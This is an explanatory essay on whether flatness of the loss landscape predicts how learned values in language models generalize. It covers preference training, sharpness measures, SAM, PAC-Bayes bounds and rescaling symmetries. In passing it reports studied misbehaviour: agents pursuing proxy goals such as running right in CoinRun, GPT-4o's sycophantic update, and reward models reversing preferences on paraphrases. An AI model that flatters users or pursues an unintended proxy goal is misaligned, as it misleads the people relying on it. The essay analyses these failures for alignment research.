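# Can loss-landscape flatness tell us whether learned values will generalize?

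## What it means for learned values to generalize

A neural network is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the *loss*, a score of how badly the network does on its training data. Imagine each possible setting of the parameters as a place on a map, with the loss as the height of the ground. Training moves downhill and ends near the bottom of a valley, called a *minimum*. A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly as the parameters move away from it, and sharp if the loss rises steeply. Researchers have argued since the 1990s that networks at flat minima *generalize* better, meaning that they do better on data they never trained on. It is much less clear whether flatness also tells us anything about a model's learned values. "Learned values" here means the preferences, goals and safety behaviour that show in a model's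 choices, and implies nothing about inner experience.

Even if a model trained on human preferences picks the approved answer in every training comparison, it may not do so in a new kind of situation. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment that shows this. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with some statement. The researchers wrote four answers that expressed agreement, marked as preferred, and four that expressed disagreement, marked as rejected. They then trained two types of reward model (a model that scores answers) from the same language models, with the same data and the same loss. Both types ranked every training comparison correctly. When the researchers reworded the answers without changing their meaning, one type still scored 100%. The other scored about 2%, where guessing would give 50%, so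 it now preferred the disagreeing answer nearly every time.

The reworded answers were *out-of-distribution*, meaning they came from a different statistical source than the training data. New examples from the same source would have been *in-distribution*. Because data can be out-of-distribution in very different ways, a claim that a model "generalizes out of distribution" means little unless it specifies how the data changed. In a larger test on general chat data, the type of reward model that had failed on rewording did as well as the other type, or better, when the subject changed to mathematics and code.

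### How training shapes preferences

Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. They then change which answers it gives, using some mix of the following methods.

Supervised fine-tuning works by imitation. Trainers collect prompts with good answers, and the loss sums the negative log probability the model assigns to each token of the good answer. Lowering this loss makes the demonstrated answer more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts this token-level training with preference methods, which evaluate whole responses. Demonstrations also never show the model an answer to avoid.

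Reward-model training turns comparisons into scores. People see several answers to one prompt and say which they prefer. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ for prompt $x$ depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the answer people chose. With no gap, the model gives that answer a probability of 50%, and the loss is 0.69. With a gap of 2, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. The loss also never reaches zero. A model that already ranks every pair correctly can keep lowering it by widening the gaps, so the "minimum"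 such a model occupies is often just the point where training stopped.

Reinforcement learning then uses the reward to change the language model itself, which in this role goes by the name of *policy*, $\pi$. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective:

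$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalizes drift from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with $\beta$ setting the penalty's strength. It keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. This matters because the method itself causes a distribution shift. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the feedback comes from one distribution of responses and the optimized policy creates another. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer.

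Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective above, whose best policy has a known form: $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divided by a constant that depends only on the prompt. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term for the prompt. Since Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards, the prompt term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy alone:

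$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) in effect raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. It is equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) only under certain assumptions, which is why *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) calls the equivalence conditional.

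The log-ratio in this loss is the score that collapsed on reworded answers. Razin and colleagues trace the collapse to how each training step changes the scores of new answers. They hold the network's internal representations fixed to keep the mathematics tractable. Under this assumption, a training step on an ordinary reward model raises the score of any new answer whose representation is more like the preferred answer's than the rejected one's. For the DPO-style score, the effect also depends on which tokens the answers share. When the wording differs, a step that raises the preferred answer's score can lower the score of its paraphrase.

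### Four properties that go by one name

In the plainest sense, a model generalizes if it performs well on fresh data of the same kind. Developers check this with comparisons they kept out of training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) also held out some of the labelers in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Their reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the held-out labelers 69.6% of the time. Labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. But this kind of success doesn't always carry over to other kinds of data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports that reward models trained on labels from a weaker model looked successful on matching data but failed to transfer to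 other preference datasets.

Competence under shift is a separate property. A model has it if it still does something sensible when the situation changes. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. This is a failure of capability, and such failures are usually fairly harmless.

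The same agent also shows why pursuing the intended goal under shift needs its own name. The researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent skilfully avoided every obstacle as it followed the anti-expert, and it kept collecting penalties even though it could observe them. Its training reward had been correct throughout. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on an adapted version of the video game CoinRun. They earned reward only for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end. Going to the right-hand end had always meant reaching the coin during training, so the reward could not distinguish the two goals. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of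 the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Language models raise the same difficulty with less clearly defined goals. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on identical chats about which cheeses they preferred. One copy had first been trained on documents that explained these preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a fondness for America. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. A workable test of a model's values is to give it a scenario where two values recommend different actions and see which it takes. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) use this test in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained models on single values and measured the effect across 66 values. Similarity between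 two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a rank correlation of 0.05). Similarity in the model's internal activations was a better predictor (0.45) but still left most of the pattern unexplained.

An agent can even serve its intended goals less well as it becomes more competent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a good model of the world and a biased idea of reward. Improving its model of the world makes it pursue the wrong thing more effectively. One reason to expect competence to generalize better than goals is that a capable agent that is wrong about the world tends to find out when its plan fails. An agent with a slightly wrong goal gets no such signal when its plan succeeds.

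Finally, persistence is whether a behaviour survives changes to the model's weights (another word for its parameters), such as those caused by later training, compression or random noise. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who assign trading ships according to a charter of principles. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%. In ordinary chat tests the two versions looked alike, and both endorsed the charter. Persistence is undesirable when the behaviour is harmful. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining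 generalize?* found that the harm from training on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after later training in reasoning.

### When the training target is wrong

All of this assumes that the feedback rewarded the right thing. Often it doesn't, and a model can then generalize well and still behave badly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* gives the company's early assessment that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. If people reward flattery and a model then flatters strangers on subjects it never saw in training, it has generalized well, and a training method that improved generalization would have made the flattery more reliable.

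This failure, which the literature calls *misspecification*, is separate from learning the wrong goal from correct feedback, though *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both can happen at once. The two are harder to tell apart in a real system than their definitions suggest. Shah and colleagues list InstructGPT's willingness to give harmful information as a case of learning the wrong goal from correct feedback. But Ouyang and colleagues had told their labelers to put helpfulness first during training, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation, so the feedback seems at least partly to blame. Identifying the cause requires checking what the feedback rewarded as well as how the model behaves.

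### The argument from flatness

The case for reading learned values off the loss landscape needs four premises.

1. Flatness is a property of what the model has learned, and not of how its parameters happen to write it down.
2. Flatness predicts performance on fresh data of the same kind as the training data.
3. Flatness predicts performance on data of a different kind.
4. What carries over to the new data is the intended value.

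The opening premise is needed because different parameter settings of a neural network can compute exactly the same function. If a measure of flatness gives different numbers for two such settings, it is partly measuring how the function is parameterized.

Researchers have long linked flat minima to better performance. *Flat-RLVR* (2026), which applies flatness-seeking training to reinforcement learning in language models, cites work connecting flat minima with better results on ordinary test data, on new domains and in reinforcement learning. However, *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) shows, mostly in computer vision, that standard techniques for improving generalization can make minima sharper.

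Evidence that learned values generalize to similar data, however strong, is not enough to show that they generalize to different data. Flatness describes how the loss responds to parameter changes on fixed data, whereas a distribution shift changes the data and leaves the parameters fixed. Some further fact has to connect the two, and it may hold for one kind of shift and fail for another, as the reworded answers and the mathematics problems suggest. Persistence is an exception because it does involve parameter changes. Flatness could bear on it directly, provided that the changes are small and the loss measures the behaviour of interest.

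The hardest premise to support is that the value that generalizes is the intended one. In CoinRun, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that just runs right get the same training reward. They might still differ in flatness, so flatness could in principle distinguish them, but the flatter agent would also have to be the one the designers wanted. According to Langosco and colleagues, the unintended goals that agents pick up tend to be easier to learn than the intended one, and may rest on simpler features. One old defence of flat minima is that they correspond to simple solutions. If that is right, the flatter agent might well be the one that ignores the coin.

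## Sharpness and the case for flat minima

Researchers measure flatness in several ways, which can rank the same two models differently. Most of the measures come from one approximation of how the loss changes when the parameters move a little.

Write $w$ for the parameters, $L(w)$ for the training loss and $\delta$ for a small change in the parameters. Then

$$L(w+\delta) \approx L(w) + \nabla L(w)^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\, \delta$$

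The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ lists the slope of the loss along each parameter. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which give the rate at which those slopes change. At a minimum all the slopes are zero, so the middle term drops out. The Hessian also has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the last term splits into separate pieces:

$$L(w+\delta) - L(w) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i\, \delta_i^2$$

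Here $\delta_i$ is the distance moved along direction $i$, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the curvature in that direction.

Suppose a model has just two parameters, with curvatures of 100 and 1. Moving 0.1 in the steep direction raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5, while moving equally far in the flat direction raises it by 0.005. If a reward model gives the preferred answer in a comparison a probability of 88%, raising the loss on that comparison by 0.5 lowers the probability to 53%, while raising the loss by 0.005 leaves the probability at about 88%.

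The approximation gets worse as the displacement grows. It is also slightly inaccurate for preference training, where the loss has no true minimum and the slopes never reach zero.

### Four measures of sharpness

The simplest measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, $\lambda_{\max}$, which is the curvature in the steepest direction. In the example it is 100. It ignores every other direction, so a network with one steep direction gets the same score as a network with a thousand equally steep ones. The trace, $\mathrm{tr}(H) = \sum_i \lambda_i$, adds up all the curvatures and comes to 101 in the example. It distinguishes those two networks, but it gives one direction of curvature 100 the same score as a hundred directions of curvature 1.

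The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has a billion billion entries, so nobody writes it out, but software can multiply it by a chosen vector without constructing the full matrix. The Lanczos method uses repeated multiplications to estimate the largest eigenvalue, and the Hutchinson method estimates the trace by averaging over random vectors.

Both numbers describe only the immediate surroundings of the solution. Two other measures move the parameters by a definite amount. Average sharpness is the mean rise in loss when every parameter receives independent random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$:

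$$S_{\text{avg}}(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(w+\epsilon)\big] - L(w) \;\approx\; \tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise within a distance $\rho$:

$$S_{\max}(\rho) = \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} L(w+\epsilon) - L(w) \;\approx\; \tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}$$

The approximations on the right follow from the sum over directions. Random noise contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_i\sigma^2$ on average in each direction, and the most damaging displacement lies entirely along the steepest direction.

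In a large network, average and worst-case sharpness can be very different. For example, if a network has a million parameters, with a curvature of 100 in one direction and zero in all the others, the worst displacement of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5. A random displacement of the same length raises it by 0.0000005 on average. Worst-case sharpness measures only the steepest direction, which average sharpness almost entirely misses when steep directions are rare. Which measure matters more depends on what is likely to happen to the model. Rounding the weights to save memory is roughly a random displacement, but someone who fine-tunes a model to remove its safety training chooses the direction.

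Worst-case sharpness is also hard to compute. Finding the true maximum would mean searching a space with millions of dimensions, so any practical search gives only a lower bound. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, estimated sharpness for image classifiers they had trained with searches of different lengths. The estimate was 0.17 with one search step and 2.26 with five, although test error was 2.77% in both cases.

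The size of the perturbation also matters. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared sharpness measures across many trained networks. Sharpness over larger perturbations often explained generalization much better than the Hessian measures, which sometimes failed altogether. The choice between the Hessian's trace and its largest eigenvalue usually mattered much less.

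All four measures use only the training loss, and in the plain forms given here they also depend on the scale of the parameters.

### Flat minima take fewer bits to describe

The oldest of the main arguments for flatness, from *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997), treats a trained network as a message. Suppose one person wants to send a network's weights to another. The sender can round off the weights at a flat minimum, but must send many digits at a sharp one because a small rounding error would ruin the network.

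The example with curvatures of 100 and 1 shows how much this saves. If the loss may rise by 0.005 for each weight, the steep weight can be off by 0.01 and the flat one by 0.1. Suppose both lie somewhere between −1 and 1. To locate the steep weight precisely enough, the receiver has to know which of 100 small intervals contains it, which takes about 6.6 bits. For the flat weight there are only 10 intervals, which takes 3.3 bits. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber do the same for a whole network. They draw a box around the weights, making it as wide in each direction as it can be without changing the network's outputs by more than a set tolerance. If $\Delta w_i$ is half the box's width for weight $i$, the number of bits is, up to a constant,

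$$B = -\sum_i \log_2 \Delta w_i$$

Their training method lowers an approximation of this quantity together with the training error.

The minimum description length principle links fewer bits to better generalization. According to *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993), the best model of some data is the one that, together with its errors, takes the fewest bits to describe. A more complex model can always fit the training data better, but it may do so by fitting accidents of that data that won't recur.

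Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested their method for finding flat minima on a small task with noisy data, where a network had to decide whether a point's horizontal coordinate was above zero. Because of the noise, no method could get below an error rate of 9.27%. Ten ordinary networks ended 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above this limit, while ten networks trained with the new method ended at most 0.25 points above it. In effect, the method had switched off all but one of the hidden units, along with the irrelevant vertical coordinate.

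This is a favourable case, since the correct rule was about as simple as a rule can be. The argument requires that simple rules tend to be correct. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber acknowledge that if all target functions were equally likely, no method would have a lower expected error on new data than one that only reduces training error, but they argue that real problems seem to favour simple solutions. Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, likewise cautions that favouring short descriptions isn't guaranteed to help without further assumptions about the data and the network.

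The argument also requires that the training set carries information about the test set. That is a mild assumption when both come from the same source. If they don't, a short rule can fit the training data perfectly and still be wrong elsewhere. "Go right" in CoinRun is one such rule.

### A test minimum close to the training minimum

*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) gives a more visual argument, in a sketch of the training loss and the test loss as two curves of roughly the same shape, one shifted slightly sideways. Training finds the bottom of the training curve, which is slightly to one side of the bottom of the test curve. At that point, the test loss can be far above its minimum if the valley is narrow, but is barely above it if the valley is broad. If the shift is $s$, the extra test loss is about $\tfrac{1}{2}s^\top H s$. With the curvatures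 from before, a shift of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the test loss in the steep direction and 0.005 in the flat one.

The usual objection is that this argument assumes what it needs to explain, which is why the test data should have a minimum so close to the one that training found. If we knew that, we would already know most of why the network generalizes. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had listed this as the "closeness assumption" in an earlier paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*. They also made a separate "flatness assumption", that a network can model the full data even if not all of its weights are specified exactly.

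The best reply is that the training and test data come from the same distribution, so their loss landscapes should nearly coincide. For any fixed parameters, the training loss is an average over a random sample of $n$ examples, and its typical distance from the true average is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 examples, the typical error is a hundredth of the spread in loss between individual examples. A flat region also contains many slightly different versions of the same behaviour, so there is a good chance that one of them suits the test data too.

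I think this reply is right as far as it goes, but it doesn't go all the way.

Training chooses the parameters using the examples in the sample, so sampling errors can make the model look more accurate than it is. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) describes an extreme case, in which large networks can fit their training images almost perfectly even after researchers replace the labels with random ones. Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so no nearby setting of the parameters predicts new random labels better than chance, even though the old and new labels come from the same source. A common source is therefore not enough for a network to do about as well on new data as on its training data. The network must also have found a pattern that the two sets of data share.

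The sketch also wrongly treats the size of the shift as unrelated to the curvature. Suppose the test loss equals the training loss plus a tilt with a slope of 1 in each direction. The test minimum then moves by 0.01 in the steep direction and by 1 in the flat direction, because a tilt shifts the bottom of a broad valley further. The extra test loss, measured from the new minimum, is 0.005 in the steep direction and 0.5 in the flat one, the reverse of the earlier result. In the textbook case of fitting a correct statistical model by maximum likelihood, the typical tilt grows with the square root of the curvature, so the typical extra loss is the same in both directions. The advantage of flat minima in this picture therefore depends on how the test loss differs from the training loss, and the curvature of the training loss alone isn't enough to determine that.

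### Guarantees for a noisy model

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") make no assumption about where the test minimum lies. They apply to a model whose weights carry random noise. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses a distribution $P$ over possible weights, called the prior. After training, the researcher chooses a second distribution $Q$, usually a cloud of noise around the trained weights. For a random training set of $n$ examples, with a probability of at least 95%, every choice of $Q$ satisfies

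$$\text{true error of } Q \;\le\; \text{training error of } Q + \sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log(20n)}{2(n-1)}}$$

Both errors are averages over the noise. The training error of $Q$ is the model's own training error plus its average sharpness, measured here in errors. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $Q$ is from the prior. If $Q$ and the prior are both Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the prior is centred on the starting weights $w_0$, the divergence equals $\lVert w - w_0\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2$.

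A network at a flat minimum gets a better guarantee because it can take more noise in its weights without making more training errors. With 50,000 training examples and weights that have moved a distance of 10 from their starting point, the square root comes to 22 percentage points for noise of 0.1 per weight and 11 for noise of 0.2. But a flat minimum very far from the prior may get no useful guarantee, which is why Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, argue that low sharpness cannot ensure generalization by itself and must be combined with a measure such as the size of the weights.

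Dziugaite and Roy showed that such bounds can be informative for real networks. On a two-class version of a handwritten-digit task, they searched for the noise distribution that gave the best bound, and guaranteed that the error was below 16–22%, depending on the network. These bounds were loose, since the error on held-out data was around 3%, but earlier bounds for networks with far more parameters than examples had typically guaranteed nothing.

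The guarantee covers the noisy network, but developers would deploy the network without noise. To extend the guarantee to that network, Foret and colleagues assume that adding noise doesn't lower the test loss on average. They then replace the average loss over noise with the maximum loss within a distance $\rho$, which gives a bound in terms of worst-case sharpness. The other term in their bound grows with the number of parameters, and it will usually exceed 1 in a network with more parameters than examples. An error rate can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound then guarantees nothing about it. Their theorem is better read as a motivation for a training method.

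Above all, the proof requires that the training examples be drawn independently from the same distribution as the test examples. (Other bounds allow the distributions to differ, but add a term for the difference.) For a reward model, the guarantee would cover new comparisons of the kind its labelers judged, but not the reworded answers on which Razin and colleagues' reward models failed. It would also cover only agreement with the labels, regardless of what the labels rewarded.

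### Large batches and sharp minima

Much of the modern interest in flatness goes back to experiments by Keskar and colleagues in 2016. Training usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Larger batches make better use of parallel hardware, but engineers had noticed that they often produced worse models. Keskar and colleagues trained each of six networks, on images, handwritten digits or speech, with batches of 256 examples and with batches of a tenth of the training set. Networks trained with either batch size fitted the training data almost perfectly. The large-batch networks were less accurate on test data in all six cases, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points.

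The large-batch solutions were also much sharper. The researchers used a version of worst-case sharpness, the largest rise in loss within a small box around the solution, expressed as a percentage of one plus the loss at the solution. On one image network, the score was 13 with small batches and 422 with large ones. The loss around the large-batch solutions rose steeply in only about 5% of directions. The researchers proposed that the noisy gradients from small batches knock the parameters out of narrow valleys but not broad ones.

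The paper's results give some reason for caution about inferring accuracy from sharpness. On the handwritten digits, large batches made the solution about 170 times sharper but lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. In another image network, they made it about 9 times sharper and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. When the researchers added shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of the training images, large-batch training roughly caught up in accuracy but its solutions remained sharp, so sharpness no longer went with poor accuracy as it had in the original comparison. One large-batch network, with a sharpness of 271, beat its small-batch counterpart by 2.8 points.

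*Train longer, generalize better* (2017) later traced the accuracy gap to a simpler cause, which is that larger batches give fewer updates in each pass through the data. With 50,000 images, a batch of 256 gives about 195 updates per pass, and a batch of 5,000 gives ten. The paper closed the gap by changing the training schedule. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that researchers have also trained on the ImageNet image collection with batches of up to 8,192 without losing accuracy, by adjusting the learning rate.

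The link between batch size and flatness has held up better. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that smaller batches led to wider valleys and larger batches to deeper, lower-loss ones in language models with 93 and 170 million parameters. They recommend starting with small batches and switching to larger ones late in training, which gives up some flatness for a lower loss.

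### Sharpness-aware minimization

If flat minima are better, one can look for them directly. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced, replaces the ordinary training loss with the highest loss nearby:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon)$$

They add the usual penalty on large weights. Solving the inner maximization exactly would be far too slow, so SAM approximates it with a single uphill step. Each update works as follows:

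1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss on a batch at the current parameters $w$.
2. Move uphill a distance $\rho$ along it, to $w + \hat\epsilon$, where $\hat\epsilon = \rho\, g / \lVert g\rVert$.
3. Compute a second gradient, $\tilde g$, at this higher point.
4. Go back to $w$ and take the downhill step from there, using the second gradient: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\tilde g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

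An example with one parameter shows why this makes narrow valleys hard to stay in. Suppose the parameter is 0.001 from the bottom of a valley with curvature 100, the learning rate is 0.01, and $\rho = 0.05$. The slope there is 0.1, so ordinary gradient descent moves the parameter by 0.001, straight to the bottom. SAM first climbs to 0.051 from the bottom, where the slope is 5.1, so it moves the parameter by 0.051 from its starting point, to 0.05 on the other side. From then on, the parameter swings back and forth across the valley without settling. In a valley with curvature 1, SAM's first step would move it by only about 0.0005.

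SAM needs two gradients per update, so it takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. To compensate, Foret and colleagues ran ordinary training for twice as long, and SAM still did better on nearly all of their image tasks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, it cut one network's error from 2.2% to 1.6%. It also found flatter solutions. In another network, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at the end of training was about 1 with SAM and about 24 without it.

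SAM also worked well with wrong labels. When the researchers randomized 60% of the training labels, ordinary training reached 48% accuracy on correctly labelled test images, and SAM reached 90.5%. This seems promising for handling the random mistakes in human feedback, but nothing in this experiment suggests that SAM would reduce the effect of consistent ones, such as labelers' preference for flattery. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples, while consistent ones all push the model the same way.

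It is less clear that SAM works for the reason its theorem suggests. The theorem concerns sharpness over the whole training set, but in practice SAM looks for the worst displacement separately for each small group of examples. Smaller groups gave better generalization, and sharpness measured on small groups also predicted it better. SAM also leaves out some second-order terms in the exact gradient of its objective to save time. Puzzlingly, test error got worse when Foret and colleagues put them back in.

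Even if lowering sharpness improves a model, comparing the sharpness of two finished models may not show which will generalize better. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. Weight decay often improves test performance, but weight size is an unreliable guide to generalization because two networks that compute exactly the same function can have weights of very different sizes.

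## How rescaling changes sharpness

The argument from flatness starts from the premise that flatness belongs to what a model has learned, and not to how its parameters write it down. A network with only two weights is enough to put this in doubt. It multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and it has to return 1 when the input is 1. Its loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$$

Any two weights whose product is 1 solve the task perfectly. All such pairs also compute the same function, which returns its input unchanged. At any of these solutions the Hessian is

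$$H=\begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 1\\ 1 & w_1^2\end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues are zero and $w_1^2+w_2^2$. At (1, 1) the larger one is 2. At (10, 0.1) it is 100.01, although no input could ever reveal a difference between the two networks.

Worst-case sharpness changes too. Within a distance of 0.1 from (1, 1), the loss rises by at most about 0.011. From (10, 0.1), a step of 0.1 can reduce the second weight to zero, so that the network returns zero for every input and the loss is 0.5.

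### Rescaling a real network

A *reparametrization* is a change of parameters that leaves every output the same. Larger networks allow many of them. A common building block, the ReLU unit, passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, so multiplying its input by a positive number $\alpha$ also multiplies its output by $\alpha$. Multiplying all the weights into a layer of ReLU units by $\alpha$ and dividing all the weights out of it by $\alpha$ therefore leaves the network's function unchanged.

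Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that this rescaling divides second derivatives within the first set of weights by $\alpha^2$, multiplies those within the second set by $\alpha^2$, and leaves the mixed ones unchanged. A suitable $\alpha$ can therefore make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace arbitrarily large. In a deeper network, rescaling several layers at once can raise most of the nonzero eigenvalues, so counting steep directions instead of measuring the steepest doesn't solve the problem. If one solution generalizes well and another generalizes badly, rescaling can always make the good one sharper than the bad one without changing the function it computes.

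Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's original definition of a flat minimum, a large connected region where the error hardly changes, fails in the opposite way. Dinh and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this region has infinite volume around every minimum unless a layer's weights are all zero, so the definition makes all these minima equally flat. In the two-weight example, the region is a strip along the curve $w_1w_2=1$, which narrows too slowly as it runs outwards for its area to be finite.

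Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have similar symmetries. In a basic attention layer, which determines how much each token draws on the others, the query and key weight matrices affect the output only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the output unchanged.

The best defence of the plain measures is that ordinary training rarely ends at very lopsided solutions. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent cannot settle where the curvature is above 20, so it would leave (10, 0.1). Weight decay penalizes $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which in this example is also the sharpness, so it pushes the weights towards (1, 1). Both effects make it safer to compare networks that share a training recipe, but they help less when the networks differ in learning rate, weight decay or depth. For example, a chain of ten weights that does the same task has a largest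 eigenvalue of at least 10, five times the minimum for a chain of two. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) derives a lower bound that also grows linearly with depth for networks of linear layers.

Dinh and colleagues also argue, more generally, that sharpness means little until one specifies the parametrization. Recording a weight in units ten times larger multiplies its curvature by 100, and stretching the scale unevenly can make either of two minima look flatter than the other. Measuring sensitivity to inputs instead doesn't avoid the problem, because the result depends on how one represents the inputs and what counts as a small change to them. Moving an image sideways by a few pixels hardly matters to a person but can change the pixel values a great deal.

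### Confidence also changes curvature

Preference training has another way to change sharpness. Suppose a reward model has one weight $w$ and scores the gap between two answers as $wx$, where $x$ is some measured difference between them. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the loss and curvature for one comparison are

$$L(w) = -\log\sigma(wx), \qquad L''(w) = x^2\,\sigma(wx)\,\big(1-\sigma(wx)\big)$$

For a comparison with $x=1$, the model with $w=1$ gives the preferred answer a probability of 73%, and the curvature is 0.197. With $w=5$, the probability is 99.3% and the curvature is 0.0066, about 30 times lower. Yet both models rank every pair of answers the same way, in training and in any new situation, because the sign of $wx$ is the same for every positive $w$.

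Raising $w$ changes the model's outputs but not which answers it prefers, whereas rescaling layers leaves all outputs unchanged. Whether a good measure should ignore the change depends on how the model is used. If the model only has to pick the better of two answers, the change doesn't matter. But if its scores are used to train a language model, multiplying every reward by 5 has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the drift penalty, $\beta$, by 5, so the policy will move further from its starting point.

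Confidence can also make a flat model look worse on new data. If the model ranks a new comparison wrongly, with $x=-1$, its loss is 1.3 at $w=1$ and 5.0 at $w=5$. The model with $w=5$ is flatter and makes the same mistakes, but it has a higher test loss.

### Adaptive sharpness

The simplest repair for rescaling is to measure changes in proportion to the weights. In *ASAM*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) define adaptive sharpness as

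$$\max_{\lVert T_w^{-1}\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} L(w+\epsilon) - L(w), \qquad T_w = \mathrm{diag}\big(|w_1|,\dots,|w_k|\big)$$

A weight of 10 may now move 100 times as far as a weight of 0.1. If $u_i$ is each displacement as a fraction of its weight, the perturbed product in the two-weight network is $w_1w_2(1+u_1)(1+u_2)$. Since $w_1w_2=1$ at every solution, this product depends only on $u_1$ and $u_2$. For $\rho=0.1$, the adaptive sharpness is about 0.011 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The same substitution proves that adaptive sharpness is unchanged by any rescaling of individual weights that preserves the loss, including the rescaling of single neurons. The training method, ASAM, is SAM with this search region. In the paper's experiments, adaptive sharpness tracked generalization better than ordinary sharpness.

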